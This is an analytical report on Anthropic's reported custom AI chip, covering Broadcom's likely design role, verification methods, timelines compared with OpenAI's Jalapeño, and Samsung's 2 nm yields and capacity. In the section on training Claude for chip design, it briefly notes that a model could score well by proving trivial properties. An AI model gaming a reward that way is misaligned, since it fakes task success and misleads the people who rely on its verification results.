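Anthropic would probably decide what the chip does and write its central logic. Broadcom would turn that logic into a layout, add the high-speed links and oversee production. Anthropic's job advertisements and the October reports both fit this arrangement, and OpenAI used a similar one for Jalapeño. If Anthropic matched OpenAI's fastest pace, its first chips could enter service in 2028, but 2029 or later is more likely.

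### From measurements to a layout

Designing a custom chip starts with measuring the work it will do. Engineers record which matrix sizes a company's models use, how long prompts and answers are, and how much time today's accelerators spend waiting for memory or for one another. Anthropic can collect all this from serving Claude. Architects then simulate many designs with different numbers of arithmetic units or amounts of on-chip memory, and compare their speed, power use and area. *The EDA Primer* (Wong, Patel and Kundojjala, 2026) says companies increasingly need to tell suppliers at this early stage how many wafers and how much memory and packaging they will want.

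Next, engineers write the logic as RTL (register transfer level) code. It specifies which values move between the chip's small storage cells on each tick of the clock, and what happens to them on the way. In most large chips, only 20–30% of this code is custom, according to Wong and colleagues. The rest is licensed or reused blocks, such as the connection to a server's central processor.

Verification takes up to 70% of a project's effort. Typically, a program generates millions of random but legal inputs, feeds them to a simulated chip and compares the results with those of a reference model. Simulation is slow, so teams also load the design onto large arrays of FPGAs, which run at about 50 MHz, roughly a thousand times faster than software simulation. Work that a 2 GHz chip does in one second takes an array 40 seconds and a software simulation about 11 hours. The arrays also let programmers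 start on the chip's software months before the chip exists.

Once the tests have covered enough cases and no serious bugs remain, the team freezes the code and full physical design can begin. Software converts the code into logic gates, picks a ready-drawn version of each gate from a library for the foundry's process, places the gates on the die and routes the wires between them. Signals have to arrive on time even if the supply voltage is, say, 10% low. If they don't, the engineers rework the logic.

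The gate library ties the layout to one foundry. According to Wong and colleagues, replacing the library causes more rework than any other step in moving a design to a new foundry. Anthropic could therefore work on the architecture and much of the RTL before choosing between Samsung and TSMC, but changing foundries during physical design would be expensive.

### From tape-out to volume production

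After tape-out, the foundry makes a set of masks, the stencils for printing each layer of the chip. A set for an advanced process costs tens of millions of dollars. The wafers then spend three to four months in the factory. When the first packaged chips arrive, engineers power them up and look for faults that the simulations missed.

The first version of a chip, usually labelled A0, rarely goes into production. Fixing its flaws requires new masks and more months of work, but the team can use the flawed chips in the meantime. OpenAI ran its August benchmarks on the A0 version of Jalapeño while the foundry was already making the next version, B0, which Shan and colleagues expect to deliver about 25% more performance per watt. Once a version is good enough, the foundry increases production and works on raising the yield.

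According to HotHardware's *OpenAI And Broadcom Reveal Jalapeño AI Chip*, a high-performance chip on a leading process usually takes two to three years to go from concept to tape-out. Manufacturing the first version and then a corrected one adds six to eight months. Including testing, a normal project takes roughly three to four years to reach volume production.

### What Broadcom supplies

Google's TPU is the established example of Broadcom's role. Google sets the architecture, and Broadcom turns it into a chip that a foundry can make. Broadcom's chief executive, Hock Tan, described a similar offer to investors in March 2026. It included silicon design, process technology, advanced packaging, networking and multi-year supply agreements, according to his remarks in CRN's *Broadcom CEO Explains $100B Chip Vision, Nvidia, VMware And Supply Chain Success* (2026).

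The high-speed links between chips may be the hardest part for a newcomer to replace. They rely on a circuit called a SerDes (serializer/deserializer), which takes bits from many slower wires inside the chip, sends them one after another down a single fast lane, and spreads them out again at the other end. Jalapeño has 32 such lanes, each carrying 25 GB/s. At that speed even a short copper cable distorts the signal badly, and the receiver has to reconstruct it. Wong and colleagues note that a customer can use Broadcom's links if Broadcom also handles the rest of the chip design. So a company that wants the links has a strong reason to give Broadcom the layout as well.

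The memory needs its own interface circuits. With eight HBM3E stacks, the reported chip would have 8,192 data lines. Each line would have to deliver a new bit about every 0.13 nanoseconds to reach 8 TB/s in total. A design partner can supply these circuits as a finished block, or the customer can license them from a specialist. Anthropic says its own team's tasks include selecting such circuits and testing them on the first chips, so it may want to help choose them even if Broadcom does the layout.

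Tan also told investors that Broadcom had secured its supply of advanced wafers, HBM and substrates (the boards at the base of chip packages) for 2026 through 2028. A first-time chip designer would struggle to get all three during a shortage. Anthropic would have less need for Broadcom's supply if Samsung provided both the wafers and the memory.

### Do the job advertisements contradict the October reports?

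TechPowerUp credits Broadcom with the chip's "design and implementation", while Anthropic has been advertising for its own chip designers. "Design" can mean anything from choosing the architecture to positioning the gates, so both companies could be designing parts of the chip. The table shows how well five possible divisions of the work fit the two sets of evidence.

| Division of work | Anthropic's advertisements | October reports |
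|---|---|---|
| Anthropic writes the architecture and central logic; Broadcom does the layout, links and packaging | Fits well | Fits if "design" means physical design |
| Anthropic sets requirements and writes a few blocks; Broadcom writes most of the logic and does the layout | Fits partly | Fits well |
| Broadcom leads a first chip while Anthropic's team prepares for a later one | Fits | Fits well |
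| Broadcom designs the whole chip and Anthropic only buys it | Conflicts | Fits well |
| Anthropic does everything up to tape-out itself | Conflicts | Conflicts |

The first arrangement is the simplest explanation. Anthropic's August advertisement describes engineers who set up the process for writing RTL and regularly hand releases to a partner, which would make little sense if the partner wrote nearly all the code. A separate advertisement, for a manager to run the chip programme, calls it "a partner-heavy program by design". It lists design-services companies, suppliers of ready-made circuits, a foundry, and packaging and testing firms as outside partners, which rules out a chip made entirely in-house.

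Even in the first arrangement, the two companies' work would overlap somewhat. Anthropic wants its engineers to make quick trial layouts of critical blocks to see the real area and power use and adjust the architecture. Broadcom would still produce the layout that goes to the foundry.

If Broadcom led work on the first chip, that would help explain why detailed figures were reported only two months after Anthropic confirmed that it was building a team. Broadcom could have started with a few of Anthropic's architects while Anthropic kept hiring. But no report mentions two chips, and the job advertisements don't specify which generation the new engineers would work on.

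### Anthropic's chip team so far

Anthropic had no dedicated chip team in April 2026, according to TNW. It has since hired Clive Chan, who helped build OpenAI's chip programme, and TNW took this as a sign that Anthropic had moved from exploring the idea to developing a chip. The August advertisement offers $320,000 to $485,000 a year and requires applicants to have contributed directly to a chip that shipped. It describes a small group covering eight specialities, including logic design, verification, physical design and packaging.

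Those specialities overlap with almost everything Broadcom would do. Anthropic needs people who can check a partner's work, and the same people could take over more of it in later chips. According to the advertisement, the new engineers would also help decide what Anthropic should build, buy or license, and where it should take "design authority" instead of relying on partners. Anthropic may not have settled the division of work by August.

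Anthropic is also recruiting for the surrounding equipment. Its job listing *Technical Program Manager, Hardware Systems* describes a project to build custom boards, racks, links, power and cooling, with outside manufacturers producing the parts. In OpenAI's project, the manufacturer Celestica contributed the boards and racks.

### Designing the chip and the model together

Anthropic told Business Insider that it would design its hardware and models together so that Claude runs faster and more efficiently. Suppose, for example, that a chip's matrix-multiplying unit handles blocks 256 columns wide. A matrix with 300 columns takes up two blocks, or 512 columns' worth of work, so 41% of the capacity is wasted. The chip's designers could make the unit 128 columns wide, which would cut the waste to 22%. The model's designers could choose 256 columns instead of 300, which would eliminate it.

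Anthropic can already adapt its models to chips it doesn't own, though, by choosing matrix sizes that suit Trainium or the TPU. A custom chip would let it change the hardware as well, but only once per generation, and it would have to make those choices well before the chip started serving customers.

OpenAI's experience suggests that a close fit to one model matters less than the phrase "co-design" implies. Shan and colleagues describe Jalapeño as a general chip for inference and reject the common claim that it suits only OpenAI's models. With the help of AI, OpenAI's engineers got three open-weight models (which anyone can download) running fast on it within two months, although none had been in the original production plan. OpenAI also decided against using separate groups of chips for reading prompts and generating answers, because the balance between the two jobs keeps shifting.

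The larger benefit probably comes from having the chip designers work alongside the people who write the models and their low-level software. They know which delays waste the most time in practice and can say early if a proposed circuit would be hard to program. Anthropic's advertisement asks the chip team to work with its inference and performance engineers.

### Teaching Claude to verify chips

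Random testing can only sample a chip's behaviour. There are 2¹²⁸ possible pairs of 64-bit numbers, and a computer that checked a billion pairs a second would need about 10²² years to try them all. Formal verification uses mathematical proof instead. An engineer writes down a property that must always hold, for example that two units sharing one memory port never get access at the same time. A common way to prove it has two steps:

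1. The tool shows that the property holds when the chip starts up.
2. It shows that if the property holds in one clock cycle, it also holds in the next, whatever inputs arrive.

Together, these steps cover every cycle the chip will run. For the second step, the tool turns the circuit into logical formulas and searches for a counterexample, which is a state where the property holds followed by one where both units have access. If none exists, the proof is complete. If the tool finds one, the engineers check whether the chip could reach the first state. If it could, they fix the circuit. Otherwise, they add a condition that excludes that state and try again.

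Formal verification covers every combination of operating conditions by reasoning about them all together, although SiliconANGLE described it as simulating each one. Wong and colleagues write that the tools run out of capacity on designs dominated by wide arithmetic circuits, which make up much of an accelerator. Teams therefore use proofs mainly for control logic and communication rules, and rely on simulation for the chip as a whole. A proof also covers only the properties that engineers specify.

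In July, Anthropic advertised for an engineer to improve Claude's ability to design chips. Anthropic's *Research Engineer, Chip Design RL (Reinforcement Learning)* (2026) describes training tasks in writing RTL, verifying it (including by formal methods) and improving layouts. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks, and training strengthens the behaviour that scores well. Formal verification suits this because the tool can often determine whether a property holds without a human judge. The tasks would need careful design, since a model could also score well by proving trivial properties. Chip-design software can also be slow, and the advertisement mentions reducing that delay and working on "proxy rewards", easier-to-measure substitutes for the real goal.

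The July job is in the group that trains Claude to write code, so it is not direct evidence of how Anthropic will check its own chip. The August advertisement is better evidence. It suggests that a chip engineer might build a trial system in which Claude reviews RTL, sorts through gaps in the tests or looks for contradictions in the specification, "reporting honestly on what it did and did not do". If Claude halved the verification work in a project where verification takes 70% of the effort, total effort would fall by 35%. The schedule would shrink by less, because Claude cannot shorten the months of manufacturing.

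### OpenAI's Jalapeño

Jalapeño is the nearest precedent, since OpenAI was also an AI company designing its first chip. OpenAI began hiring a chip team in mid-2024, according to Shan and colleagues. In October 2025, OpenAI and Broadcom announced they would develop and deploy 10 gigawatts of accelerators and networking equipment, and Jalapeño went to the foundry the following month. Axios' *OpenAI fires up "Jalapeño," its first homegrown AI chip* (2026) says OpenAI provided the core design and Broadcom contributed specific knowledge. Broadcom handled the implementation and supplied networking technology.

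In its June announcement, OpenAI (2026) counted Jalapeño's nine-month design time from the initial design to tape-out. Tom's Hardware's *Broadcom and OpenAI unveil custom-built Jalapeño inference processor* describes the main die as considerably bigger than those of other inference accelerators, so a small, simple design doesn't explain the speed. But the nine months exclude preparation. Counting back from the November 2025 tape-out puts the start of design in February 2025, about seven months after hiring began. Shan and colleagues count about 16 months from the first hiring to tape-out. OpenAI's announcement also includes a more misleading summary line, that the chip went "from design to production" in nine months, when OpenAI was still qualifying it for production nine months after tape-out.

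OpenAI attributes part of the speed to its own models, which explored alternative circuits and shortened the cycle of designing, measuring and verifying. It told Shan and colleagues that AI assistance reduced the area of the matrix-multiplying circuits by 10% and of another type of arithmetic circuit by 8%. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, told CNBC that the effect on the schedule "was very surprising to us", according to All About Circuits. It is hard to say how much of the time saved came from AI, because Broadcom had years of practice with TPUs and Richard Ho, who leads OpenAI's hardware work, had worked on them at Google.

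Jalapeño was running OpenAI's software in the laboratory by June 2026. In late August OpenAI said it planned to start deploying Jalapeño by the end of the year and that a second generation was "deep in development". By early December it was not known to have announced that deployment had begun. Shan and colleagues expect production to increase gradually during 2027.

### When could Anthropic's chip arrive?

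The table assumes that Anthropic's project started in August 2026, when it confirmed it was building a team. The last two columns use Jalapeño's planned intervals of 13 months from tape-out to first use and 25 months from tape-out to the period when most of the chips arrive.

| Time needed to reach tape-out | Tape-out | First use | Most of the output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 months (Jalapeño, from initial design) | May 2027 | June 2028 | mid-2029 |
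| 16 months (Jalapeño, from first hiring) | December 2027 | January 2029 | early 2030 |
| 2 years (short end of the usual range) | August 2028 | September 2029 | late 2030 |
| 3 years (long end of the usual range) | August 2029 | September 2030 | late 2031 |

The 16-month row is the fairest comparison, because Anthropic was still recruiting in August. Any work that Broadcom or a few early hires did before then would make the dates some months earlier. For the chip to be first used before 2028, it would have to tape out by about the end of November 2026, which seems unlikely given the July reports that Anthropic had not settled on a design.

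Anthropic has some advantages that OpenAI lacked. AI models are now much better at technical work than those OpenAI used in 2025, Chan has worked on a similar project, and Broadcom has recently worked at this speed. But OpenAI used a TSMC process that was already in mass production. A Samsung 2 nm chip would need versions of Broadcom's links and memory interfaces that work on Samsung's process, and none of the reports says whether these exist.

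Jalapeño is also a single case, and an unusually successful one. Shan and colleagues write that first-generation chips are generally not competitive, and that Meta's and Microsoft's chip programmes have not succeeded despite starting much earlier. Tan disputes this about Meta. He told investors in March that Broadcom was already shipping Meta's chips. If Anthropic's chip slipped to 2029 or 2030, HBM3E memory would be very outdated, so either the reported specification would probably change or the project is further along than the public evidence suggests.

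### Broadcom's warning about scale

On Broadcom's March earnings call, Tan argued that AI companies will find it hard to make competitive chips in large numbers on their own. Tan said an AI company needs a chip that is more than good enough because it competes with Nvidia and with other AI companies. "Anybody can design a chip in a lab that works well," Tan said, but few companies could quickly produce 100,000 of them at an affordable yield.

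Tan was arguing for hiring an experienced partner, not predicting that AI companies' chip projects would fail. On the same call, he forecast that OpenAI would deploy more than a gigawatt of its first chip in 2027 with Broadcom's help.

Broadcom has a large financial interest in this argument. AI products brought in $8.4 billion of its $19.3 billion revenue that quarter, and it expected more than $100 billion from AI chips in 2027. *Inside Broadcom's Bold Move to Boost Demand for Its Chips* (Campbell and Pau, The Information) reports that Broadcom is providing a key financial backstop for a $35 billion order of chips for Anthropic, which gives it a stake in Anthropic's growth. Broadcom would earn money whether Anthropic bought more TPUs or paid for help with its own chip. It would lose business if Anthropic learned to do the work itself or chose another partner.

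Tan's warning is still reasonable. A laboratory needs only a few working chips, while volume production depends on yield, testing, packaging and a steady supply of memory. Jalapeño doesn't refute the warning, because Broadcom worked on it and OpenAI hasn't yet produced it in volume. Amazon is a better counterexample, because it makes Trainium in large numbers through its own design group, Annapurna Labs, with help from outside firms other than Broadcom. But Amazon has had a decade of practice since it bought Annapurna in 2015.

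If the October reports are right, Anthropic has already taken Tan's advice by choosing Broadcom. The reported first run of 200,000 chips is twice the number Tan gave as a test. Broadcom could not pass that test alone, because the yield would also depend on Samsung's factory.

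## Could Samsung make it?

Samsung could probably make the chip, though perhaps not cheaply at first. If half the processor dies worked, 200,000 chips would take about 12,500 wafers, a small order for a large factory. The latest estimate of Samsung's 2 nm yield is nearly 60%, but that figure is probably for a phone processor. An accelerator die several times that size would have a much lower yield.

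### SF2 and SF2P

In most advanced chips before the 2 nm generation, a transistor's current flows through an upright fin, called the channel, and the gate covers three of its sides. If such a channel is very short, some current leaks through even when the transistor is off. SF2 uses a gate-all-around design, in which the channel is a stack of thin sheets and the gate wraps around each one, so no part of the channel is far from the gate. Samsung was the first foundry to manufacture with this design, and TSMC's 2 nm process uses it too.

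Besides leaking less, these transistors can switch fully on and off with a smaller change in voltage. The energy each switch uses rises with the square of the voltage, so lowering the voltage by 10% saves 19% of the energy. For a 1,300 W chip, that saving matters more than a small gain in speed.

SF2's first product was Samsung's own phone processor, the Exynos 2600, which went into some Galaxy S26 phones in early 2026. 鲍's *三星电子2纳米良率接近60%，剑指台积电力争科技巨头订单* summarizes a September article by the South Korean outlet ChosunBiz on the process's progress. In some tests abroad, the Exynos used more power than Qualcomm's newest phone chip for the same tasks, and some observers blamed SF2. The two processors have different designs, so such tests can't show how much of the difference comes from the manufacturing process. Still, the results reflect poorly on a foundry that wants to make accelerators.

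SF2P is meant to fix this. According to 鲍, it is 12% faster than SF2, uses 25% less power, and shrinks the chip by 8%. Foundries normally quote speed and power gains as alternatives, so a designer can't have both in full. Samsung aimed to start mass production in 2026, and S&P Global (2026) said in May that second-generation 2 nm production for mobile chips was due in the second half of the year.

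If the processor in Anthropic's chip uses 1,040 W of the 1,300 W, as estimated earlier, a 25% power cut would save 260 W. Peak efficiency would rise from 3.1 to about 3.8 TOPS per watt, slightly ahead of Nvidia's B300 but far behind Jalapeño.

Design & Reuse and HardverFokusz.hu name SF2 as the process, whereas in July some outlets expected SF2P. The difference may just come from journalists using "SF2" for Samsung's whole family of 2 nm processes. TuttoAndroid's *Ecco i chip del futuro* (2026) counts six versions, up to SF2P+, which is planned for 2027 or 2028.

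If the October reports refer to the original SF2, the choice is surprising, because the chip will probably tape out in late 2027 or later, when SF2P should have been in production for about a year. A customer would have more reason to accept the older version if its engineers had begun the layout before SF2P was ready for them to use. In that case, the chip could arrive before 2029.

### Why large dies fail more often

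Tiny particles and printing flaws leave defects on every wafer, and one defect in the wrong place can ruin a die. The simplest yield model assumes that defects land at random. A die then has, on average, its area times the defect density, and the chance that it has none is:

Y = e^(−A × D)

Y is the yield, A is the die area in square centimetres and D is the number of defects per square centimetre. An 8 cm² die on a wafer with 0.1 defects per square centimetre has 0.8 defects on average, which gives a yield of 45%. A 1 cm² phone chip made on the same wafer would have a yield of 90%.

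No report gives the size of Anthropic's die, so the 8 cm² is an assumption. A standard lithography machine can print at most about 8.6 cm² in one exposure. Designers of the most powerful accelerators tend to use one or two dies of nearly that size.

They also avoid much of the loss by including spare circuits. An accelerator consists largely of identical units, so the maker can switch off a faulty one and still sell the chip. Nvidia's H100, for example, has 144 processing blocks on the die, of which Nvidia enables at most 132. In the last column of the table, up to two defects can be repaired this way if they fall within 80% of the die, and any defect in the other 20% makes the chip unusable.

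| Defects per cm² | 1 cm² die | 4 cm² die | 8 cm² die | 8 cm² die with spare units |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 90% | 67% | 45% | 83% |
| 0.2 | 82% | 45% | 20% | 63% |
| 0.5 | 61% | 14% | 2% | 17% |

Another remedy is to build the processor from several smaller dies, often called chiplets. At 0.2 defects per square centimetre, 45% of 4 cm² dies would work, compared with 20% of 8 cm² dies. The manufacturer can test the small dies before joining them, so a defect wastes 4 cm² of silicon instead of 8. But signals between dies take more time and energy than signals within one, and the connections take up space.

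### What does Samsung's 60% refer to?

ChosunBiz's industry sources, as 鲍 relays them, put SF2's yield at about 30% in mid-2025, in the fifties in January 2026, about 55% in August and nearly 60% in late September. Tom's Hardware's *Samsung's fab roadmaps examined* also put it near 55% in August, and said that was too low for Samsung to make a profit on advanced processes. These estimates come from unnamed people, and Samsung has not published the figures.

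None of these yield figures comes with a die size, and a yield means little without one. The Exynos 2600 is the chip they most likely refer to, because it was the first SF2 chip that Samsung made in large numbers. If its die is about 1 cm², a 60% yield implies 0.51 defects per square centimetre. At that defect density, an 8 cm² die would have a yield of only 1.7%, or about 17% with the spare units from the table.

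That is probably too pessimistic. Some phone chips fail because they run too slowly or use too much power, and those failures don't increase with area the way defects do. Defects also tend to cluster, which leaves more dies untouched than the formula predicts. And if the Exynos die is larger than 1 cm², the implied defect density is lower. But even a generous correction would leave the yield of a large accelerator die well below 60% on today's SF2.

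The trend is more encouraging. Yield on the same die rose from 30% to 60% in about 15 months, which means the defect density fell by 58%. Another 58% fall would bring it to about 0.22 per square centimetre at the end of 2027, and an 8 cm² die with spare units would then have a yield of nearly 60%. This projection is optimistic, because improvement usually slows once engineers have fixed the easy problems. A 50% yield is a reasonable planning assumption for a chip that tapes out around the end of 2027, but Samsung has yet to demonstrate it.

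Potential customers still had doubts in the second half of 2026. In September, Wang (2026) reported in *Samsung, Qualcomm deepen 2nm talks as pricing and yield hurdles persist* that the two companies had not settled the pricing or yield issues. On 2 December, Lee (2026) wrote in *TSMC’s 2nm Bottleneck Opens Door for Samsung, but Yield Is Key* that yield would decide whether Samsung could benefit from TSMC's shortage.

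### How many wafers would 200,000 chips need?

A wafer is 300 mm across and has an area of about 707 cm², enough for 88 dies of 8 cm² if none were lost at the edge. Rectangular dies don't fill a circle, though. A common estimate subtracts the incomplete ones:

dies per wafer ≈ πd² ÷ 4A − πd ÷ √(2A)

Here d is the wafer's diameter in millimetres and A is the die area in square millimetres. For a 300 mm wafer and an 800 mm² die, the formula gives 88 − 24, or about 64 dies.

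If each chip has two such dies, as Nvidia's B200 does, the reported first run of 200,000 chips would need 400,000 working dies. At a yield of 50%, each wafer provides 32 working dies, so the run would take 12,500 wafers. With one die per chip, it would take half as many.

The only public figure for Samsung's 2 nm capacity seems to be a goal. Tom's Hardware reports that the new factory in Taylor, Texas, is meant to start around 50,000 wafers a month. The table shows how long a factory with that capacity would take to start enough wafers for the first run if it made nothing else.

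| Yield | Wafers needed | Time at 50,000 wafers a month |
|---|---|---|
| 83% | 7,500 | 5 days |
| 50% | 12,500 | 8 days |
| 17% | 37,000 | 3 weeks |
| 2% | 312,000 | 6 months |

Samsung does not have that capacity yet, and its existing 2 nm lines in South Korea are probably smaller. At 5,000 wafers a month and a 50% yield, making 200,000 chips would take two and a half months instead of 8 days. That would still be manageable, since Anthropic could not install them all at once.

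However, Samsung's lines are filling up. Wang (2026), in *Samsung Foundry nears full utilization, but 2nm yields remain a hurdle*, reported in August that the foundry could approach full use in the second half of 2026. That forecast covers all its processes, not just 2 nm, but a customer who orders late may still have to wait. Low yields make this worse. At a 17% yield, Anthropic's order would use about three times as many wafers as at 50%, and Samsung could not sell those wafers to anyone else.

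### Putting the processor and memory in one package

An I-Cube package joins the processor and HBM through a silicon interposer, which Samsung makes itself. Samsung also sells cheaper versions with less silicon, such as Cube-E, which uses small silicon bridges only where two dies meet. HardverFokusz.hu specifies a 2.5D package, Samsung's current name for the version with the full interposer.

The parts would barely fit in a package that Samsung already sells. Its qualified design for eight HBM stacks has an interposer of "3.3x". The unit is presumably the largest area that a lithography machine can print at once, which would make the interposer about 28 cm². Two processor dies of 8 cm² take up 16 cm², and eight HBM3E stacks of roughly 1.2 cm² add nearly 10 cm². That leaves about 2 cm² for gaps. Samsung also offers larger interposers if the design needs more room.

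Packages can also fail during assembly. If each of the ten parts has a 99% chance of being attached successfully, about 90% of the packages will work. Each failure can waste two good processor dies and eight expensive memory stacks. At that rate, Samsung would have to make enough processors for about 221,000 packages to end up with 200,000 working ones, which raises the wafer estimate from 12,500 to about 13,800.

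Samsung could supply all the main parts itself, which neither TSMC nor SK hynix could do. With separate suppliers, a faulty package can start a long dispute over whose part is to blame. Samsung would have to solve the problem itself, and its engineers could adjust the memory, interposer and processor together. Design & Reuse's *Samsung and Anthropic Discuss Collaboration on 2nm AI Chips and Advanced Packaging* suggests that packaging was already part of the talks in July. But with a single supplier, one strike, accident or technical problem could stop everything.

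The memory might not come from Samsung, though. According to Fortune (2026), SK Group chairman Chey Tae-won said in July that Anthropic had asked SK hynix for supplies to make its own semiconductors. He was on stage in San Francisco with Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. It was a rare on-the-record remark about the project, made more than a week before Anthropic confirmed its chip plan. The Next Web reported that Anthropic signed supply agreements with both Samsung and SK hynix at the summit where Chey spoke.

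The first run would need 1.6 million HBM stacks if each chip had eight. Anthropic may want two suppliers for an order of that size. SK hynix memory can go into a package with a Samsung-made processor, but Samsung would then lose part of the advantage of making everything itself.

Samsung was offering 2 nm processors with HBM more than two years before the October reports. In July 2024 it announced that it would make a 2 nm AI accelerator for Preferred Networks, a Japanese AI company, with HBM in an I-Cube package. The South Korean firm Gaonchips was to design the chip, much as Broadcom reportedly would for Anthropic. The deal is weak evidence that Samsung can make such processors in volume, because no yield or performance results for the finished chip are known to be public.

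Samsung is also developing zHBM, which would put the memory on top of the processor instead of beside it. This would greatly shorten the distance data travels and make room for many more connections. According to an early September headline listed beside 鲍's article, zHBM improves performance eightfold, but the baseline is unclear. If stacking halved the energy per bit, it would save about 130 W of the 260 W estimated earlier for reading the memory.

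Heat is the main difficulty. Memory cells lose their contents faster when hot, and in a stacked design the heat from a processor of about 1,000 W might have to pass through the memory to reach the cold plate. No report connects zHBM with Anthropic's chip, and the reported HBM3E and 2.5D package suggest the ordinary side-by-side layout, so zHBM is at most a possibility for a later generation.

### South Korea or Texas?

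HardverFokusz.hu is the only outlet known to have said where the chip would be made, and it named South Korea. That is the obvious place if the chip uses the original SF2 process, as reported. Samsung makes the Exynos 2600 on SF2 at its S3 line in Hwaseong, south of Seoul. Tom's Hardware reports that the Taylor factory will be equipped for SF2P+, with trial production by the end of 2026 and full production in 2027.

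The evidence on Broadcom's orders is less consistent. The Next Web wrote in July that Samsung would make Broadcom's 2 nm products in Pyeongtaek, its largest South Korean site. But Liang (2026), in *Samsung's US 2nm ramp faces no room for error*, wrote in October that Broadcom's potential orders depended on how well Taylor performs. The analysts who expected Anthropic's chip to come from Taylor wrote in July, before any outlet had named SF2.

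Samsung's Taylor factory has a history of delays. Construction stalled during 2024 and into 2025, reportedly because Samsung lacked customers and had yield problems with the process it planned to use there. Tesla then signed a $16.5 billion contract through 2033 for a chip called AI6. According to Tom's Hardware, that chip is about six months behind schedule because of a late engineering run on the 2 nm line, and volume production is now likely in late 2027. Anthropic would be behind Tesla in line for a factory that is still working out its production process.

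Taylor would be more attractive if Anthropic's chip didn't reach volume production until 2029, because Samsung would by then have had two years of practice there with a better version of the process. Samsung also plans to build an advanced packaging plant at Taylor. Until that opens, it would probably have to ship the dies to South Korea to join them to the memory, which takes little time but removes some of the appeal of an American-made chip. South Korea is still the better guess for the reported SF2 design.

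### What did Samsung and Broadcom agree?

On 25 July 2026, Samsung and Broadcom announced a memorandum of understanding that they expect to be worth more than $200 billion through 2030. Samsung's press release (2026) describes three kinds of cooperation. The companies "plan to pursue" the supply of memory, including HBM, for Broadcom's next AI accelerators. Broadcom is to use Samsung's 2 nm and later processes for products "including Wireless Broadband Communications (WBC) solutions". The companies also expect to work together on 2.3D and 2.5D packaging for AI and networking chips.

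The companies named only wireless communications chips as products for Samsung's foundry, and Yang also singled out communications chips in the Reuters report. But TrendForce's *South Korea Announces US$950 Billion AI Semiconductor Cooperation* (2026) lists "AI chip foundry services" as part of the deal, and The Next Web described 2 nm manufacturing for AI accelerators. The press release is compatible with these broader readings, since packaging built on the 2 nm process for AI chips would make little sense if none of those chips ever used 2 nm dies, but it contains no promise that Samsung will make 2 nm dies for AI chips.

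The agreement could cover Anthropic's chip, since the word "including" allows for other products. In projects like this, the design partner often buys the wafers and sells finished chips to its customer, so Samsung might record an order for Anthropic's chip as an order from Broadcom. The separate supply agreement that The Next Web mentions could cover the chip more directly, but its contents are not public and it may be for memory alone.

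The $200 billion total doesn't show whether the deal includes Anthropic's first run, because the run would be too small a share of it. Even at TSMC's reported price of about $30,000 per wafer, 12,500 wafers would cost $375 million, less than 0.2% of the total. Samsung and Broadcom also haven't said how much of the money is for memory and how much is for manufacturing. Memory could account for most of it, given how much HBM Broadcom's accelerators need.

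Nearly three months after the announcement, Liang was still calling Broadcom's 2 nm orders "potential". The agreement does give the two companies' engineers a reason to adapt Broadcom's data links and memory interfaces to Samsung's process. Anthropic's chip would need those adapted circuits if Broadcom designed it. Wireless chips would not need all of them, so the press release is only mild evidence that this work has begun.

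### Samsung's other customers

Tesla is Samsung's largest confirmed outside customer for 2 nm chips. Most of the other well-known companies are at an earlier stage. TechSpot's *Samsung's foundry is booming as TSMC struggles with demand* (2026), citing Nikkei Asia, lists Google, Nvidia, Tesla, AMD and BYD as companies that have either placed orders or are negotiating. Its headline says Samsung "bags" Nvidia, Tesla and Qualcomm, yet Qualcomm was still negotiating three months later. Coverage of Anthropic's supposed contract also presented negotiations as a completed deal.

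AMD signed a memorandum with Samsung in March, but it covered memory, and the two would only discuss manufacturing, according to Reuters' *Samsung Elec and AMD sign MoU on AI memory, explore foundry partnership* (2026). By June the talks were reportedly about processors for 2028, according to Design & Reuse's *Samsung Foundry Reportedly in Talks with AMD for 2028 CPU Production*. Amazon and Google may also use Samsung for their server processors, Graviton 6 and Axion 3. In *Samsung pode fabricar CPUs de 2 nm para Amazon e Google* (2026), TecStudio expects no large orders for them before 2028, and in December Lee described both companies as still considering Samsung.

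Google's plans for its TPU are the most relevant to Anthropic. *消息指台積電持續生產 Google TPU 邏輯核心，三星 2 奈米則代工元件* (TechNews, 2026) reports that TSMC would continue to make the logic core, which does the arithmetic, and Samsung would make another component on its 2 nm process. *Samsung weighs outsourcing Google TPU back-end design as 2nm demand grows* (Wang, 2026) identifies a component for the tenth-generation TPU as an input/output die, which carries data in and out of the chip.

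This division would limit Google's risk. An input/output die is usually smaller than the logic core, so a larger share of them work at a given defect density, and its speed and power use matter less. Google has far more experience with custom accelerators than Anthropic, yet it would apparently try Samsung's process on the easier part first. According to the October reports, Anthropic would give Samsung the whole processor. Anthropic could copy Google's approach and leave the large dies to TSMC, but it would then still need TSMC's scarce capacity.

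Wang also reports that Samsung may hire outside firms to lay out Google's die because demand for 2 nm is stretching its own engineers. Broadcom's involvement would reduce that problem for Anthropic. Samsung's specialists would still have to support Broadcom's engineers and investigate failures on the first wafers, and every new customer probably wants those same specialists.

### Can the foundry afford it?

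Samsung's foundry has lost billions of dollars every year since 2022, according to *Samsung Foundry could finally return to profit after four years* (Farooqui, 2026). In June, analysts expected it to return to profit in the third quarter of 2026. Samsung doesn't publish separate accounts for the foundry, so it is unclear whether it did. A HardverFokusz.hu headline from 30 September said the loss could shrink considerably, which suggests that the foundry was still losing money near the end of the quarter.

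Samsung as a whole has plenty of money. *Samsung Q3 2026 Revenue Surges 127% to KRW 195.3 Trillion* (Baburajan, 2026) attributes the record revenue to demand for AI chips. *삼성전자 DX, 두 분기 연속 적자…스마트폰 6천억원·가전 2천억원 손실* (박, 2026) gives an operating profit of 107.4 trillion won, including 106.5 trillion from the semiconductor division. That division includes both memory and the foundry, but memory has been earning nearly all of the profit.

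With those profits, a weak year for the foundry is unlikely to threaten a customer's supply. Tom's Hardware similarly argues that memory earnings have given the foundry years to improve, which an independent company would not have had. The greater risk for Anthropic is that Samsung delays a factory or puts its best engineers on memory, which earns far more.

Anthropic's reported first run is too small to help reverse the foundry's deficit, despite a claim Zafar relayed in July that the order would do so. It would bring in $375 million for wafers, plus something for packaging, which is a fraction of the billions the foundry has been losing each year. It would mainly help Samsung by showing that a leading AI company trusts Samsung's 2 nm process with a large die.

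### Samsung or TSMC?

The best reason to choose Samsung is that TSMC has little spare capacity. People in the industry believe TSMC's 2 nm capacity is booked until 2028, according to 鲍. TSMC has been expanding quickly, and a September headline listed beside 鲍's article gives a target of 120,000 2 nm wafers a month by the end of 2026. Anthropic's 12,500 wafers would be about a tenth of one month's output at that rate. TSMC could probably fit in an order that small, especially if Broadcom asked, but Anthropic would have to compete with Apple, AMD and Nvidia for capacity for larger orders later.

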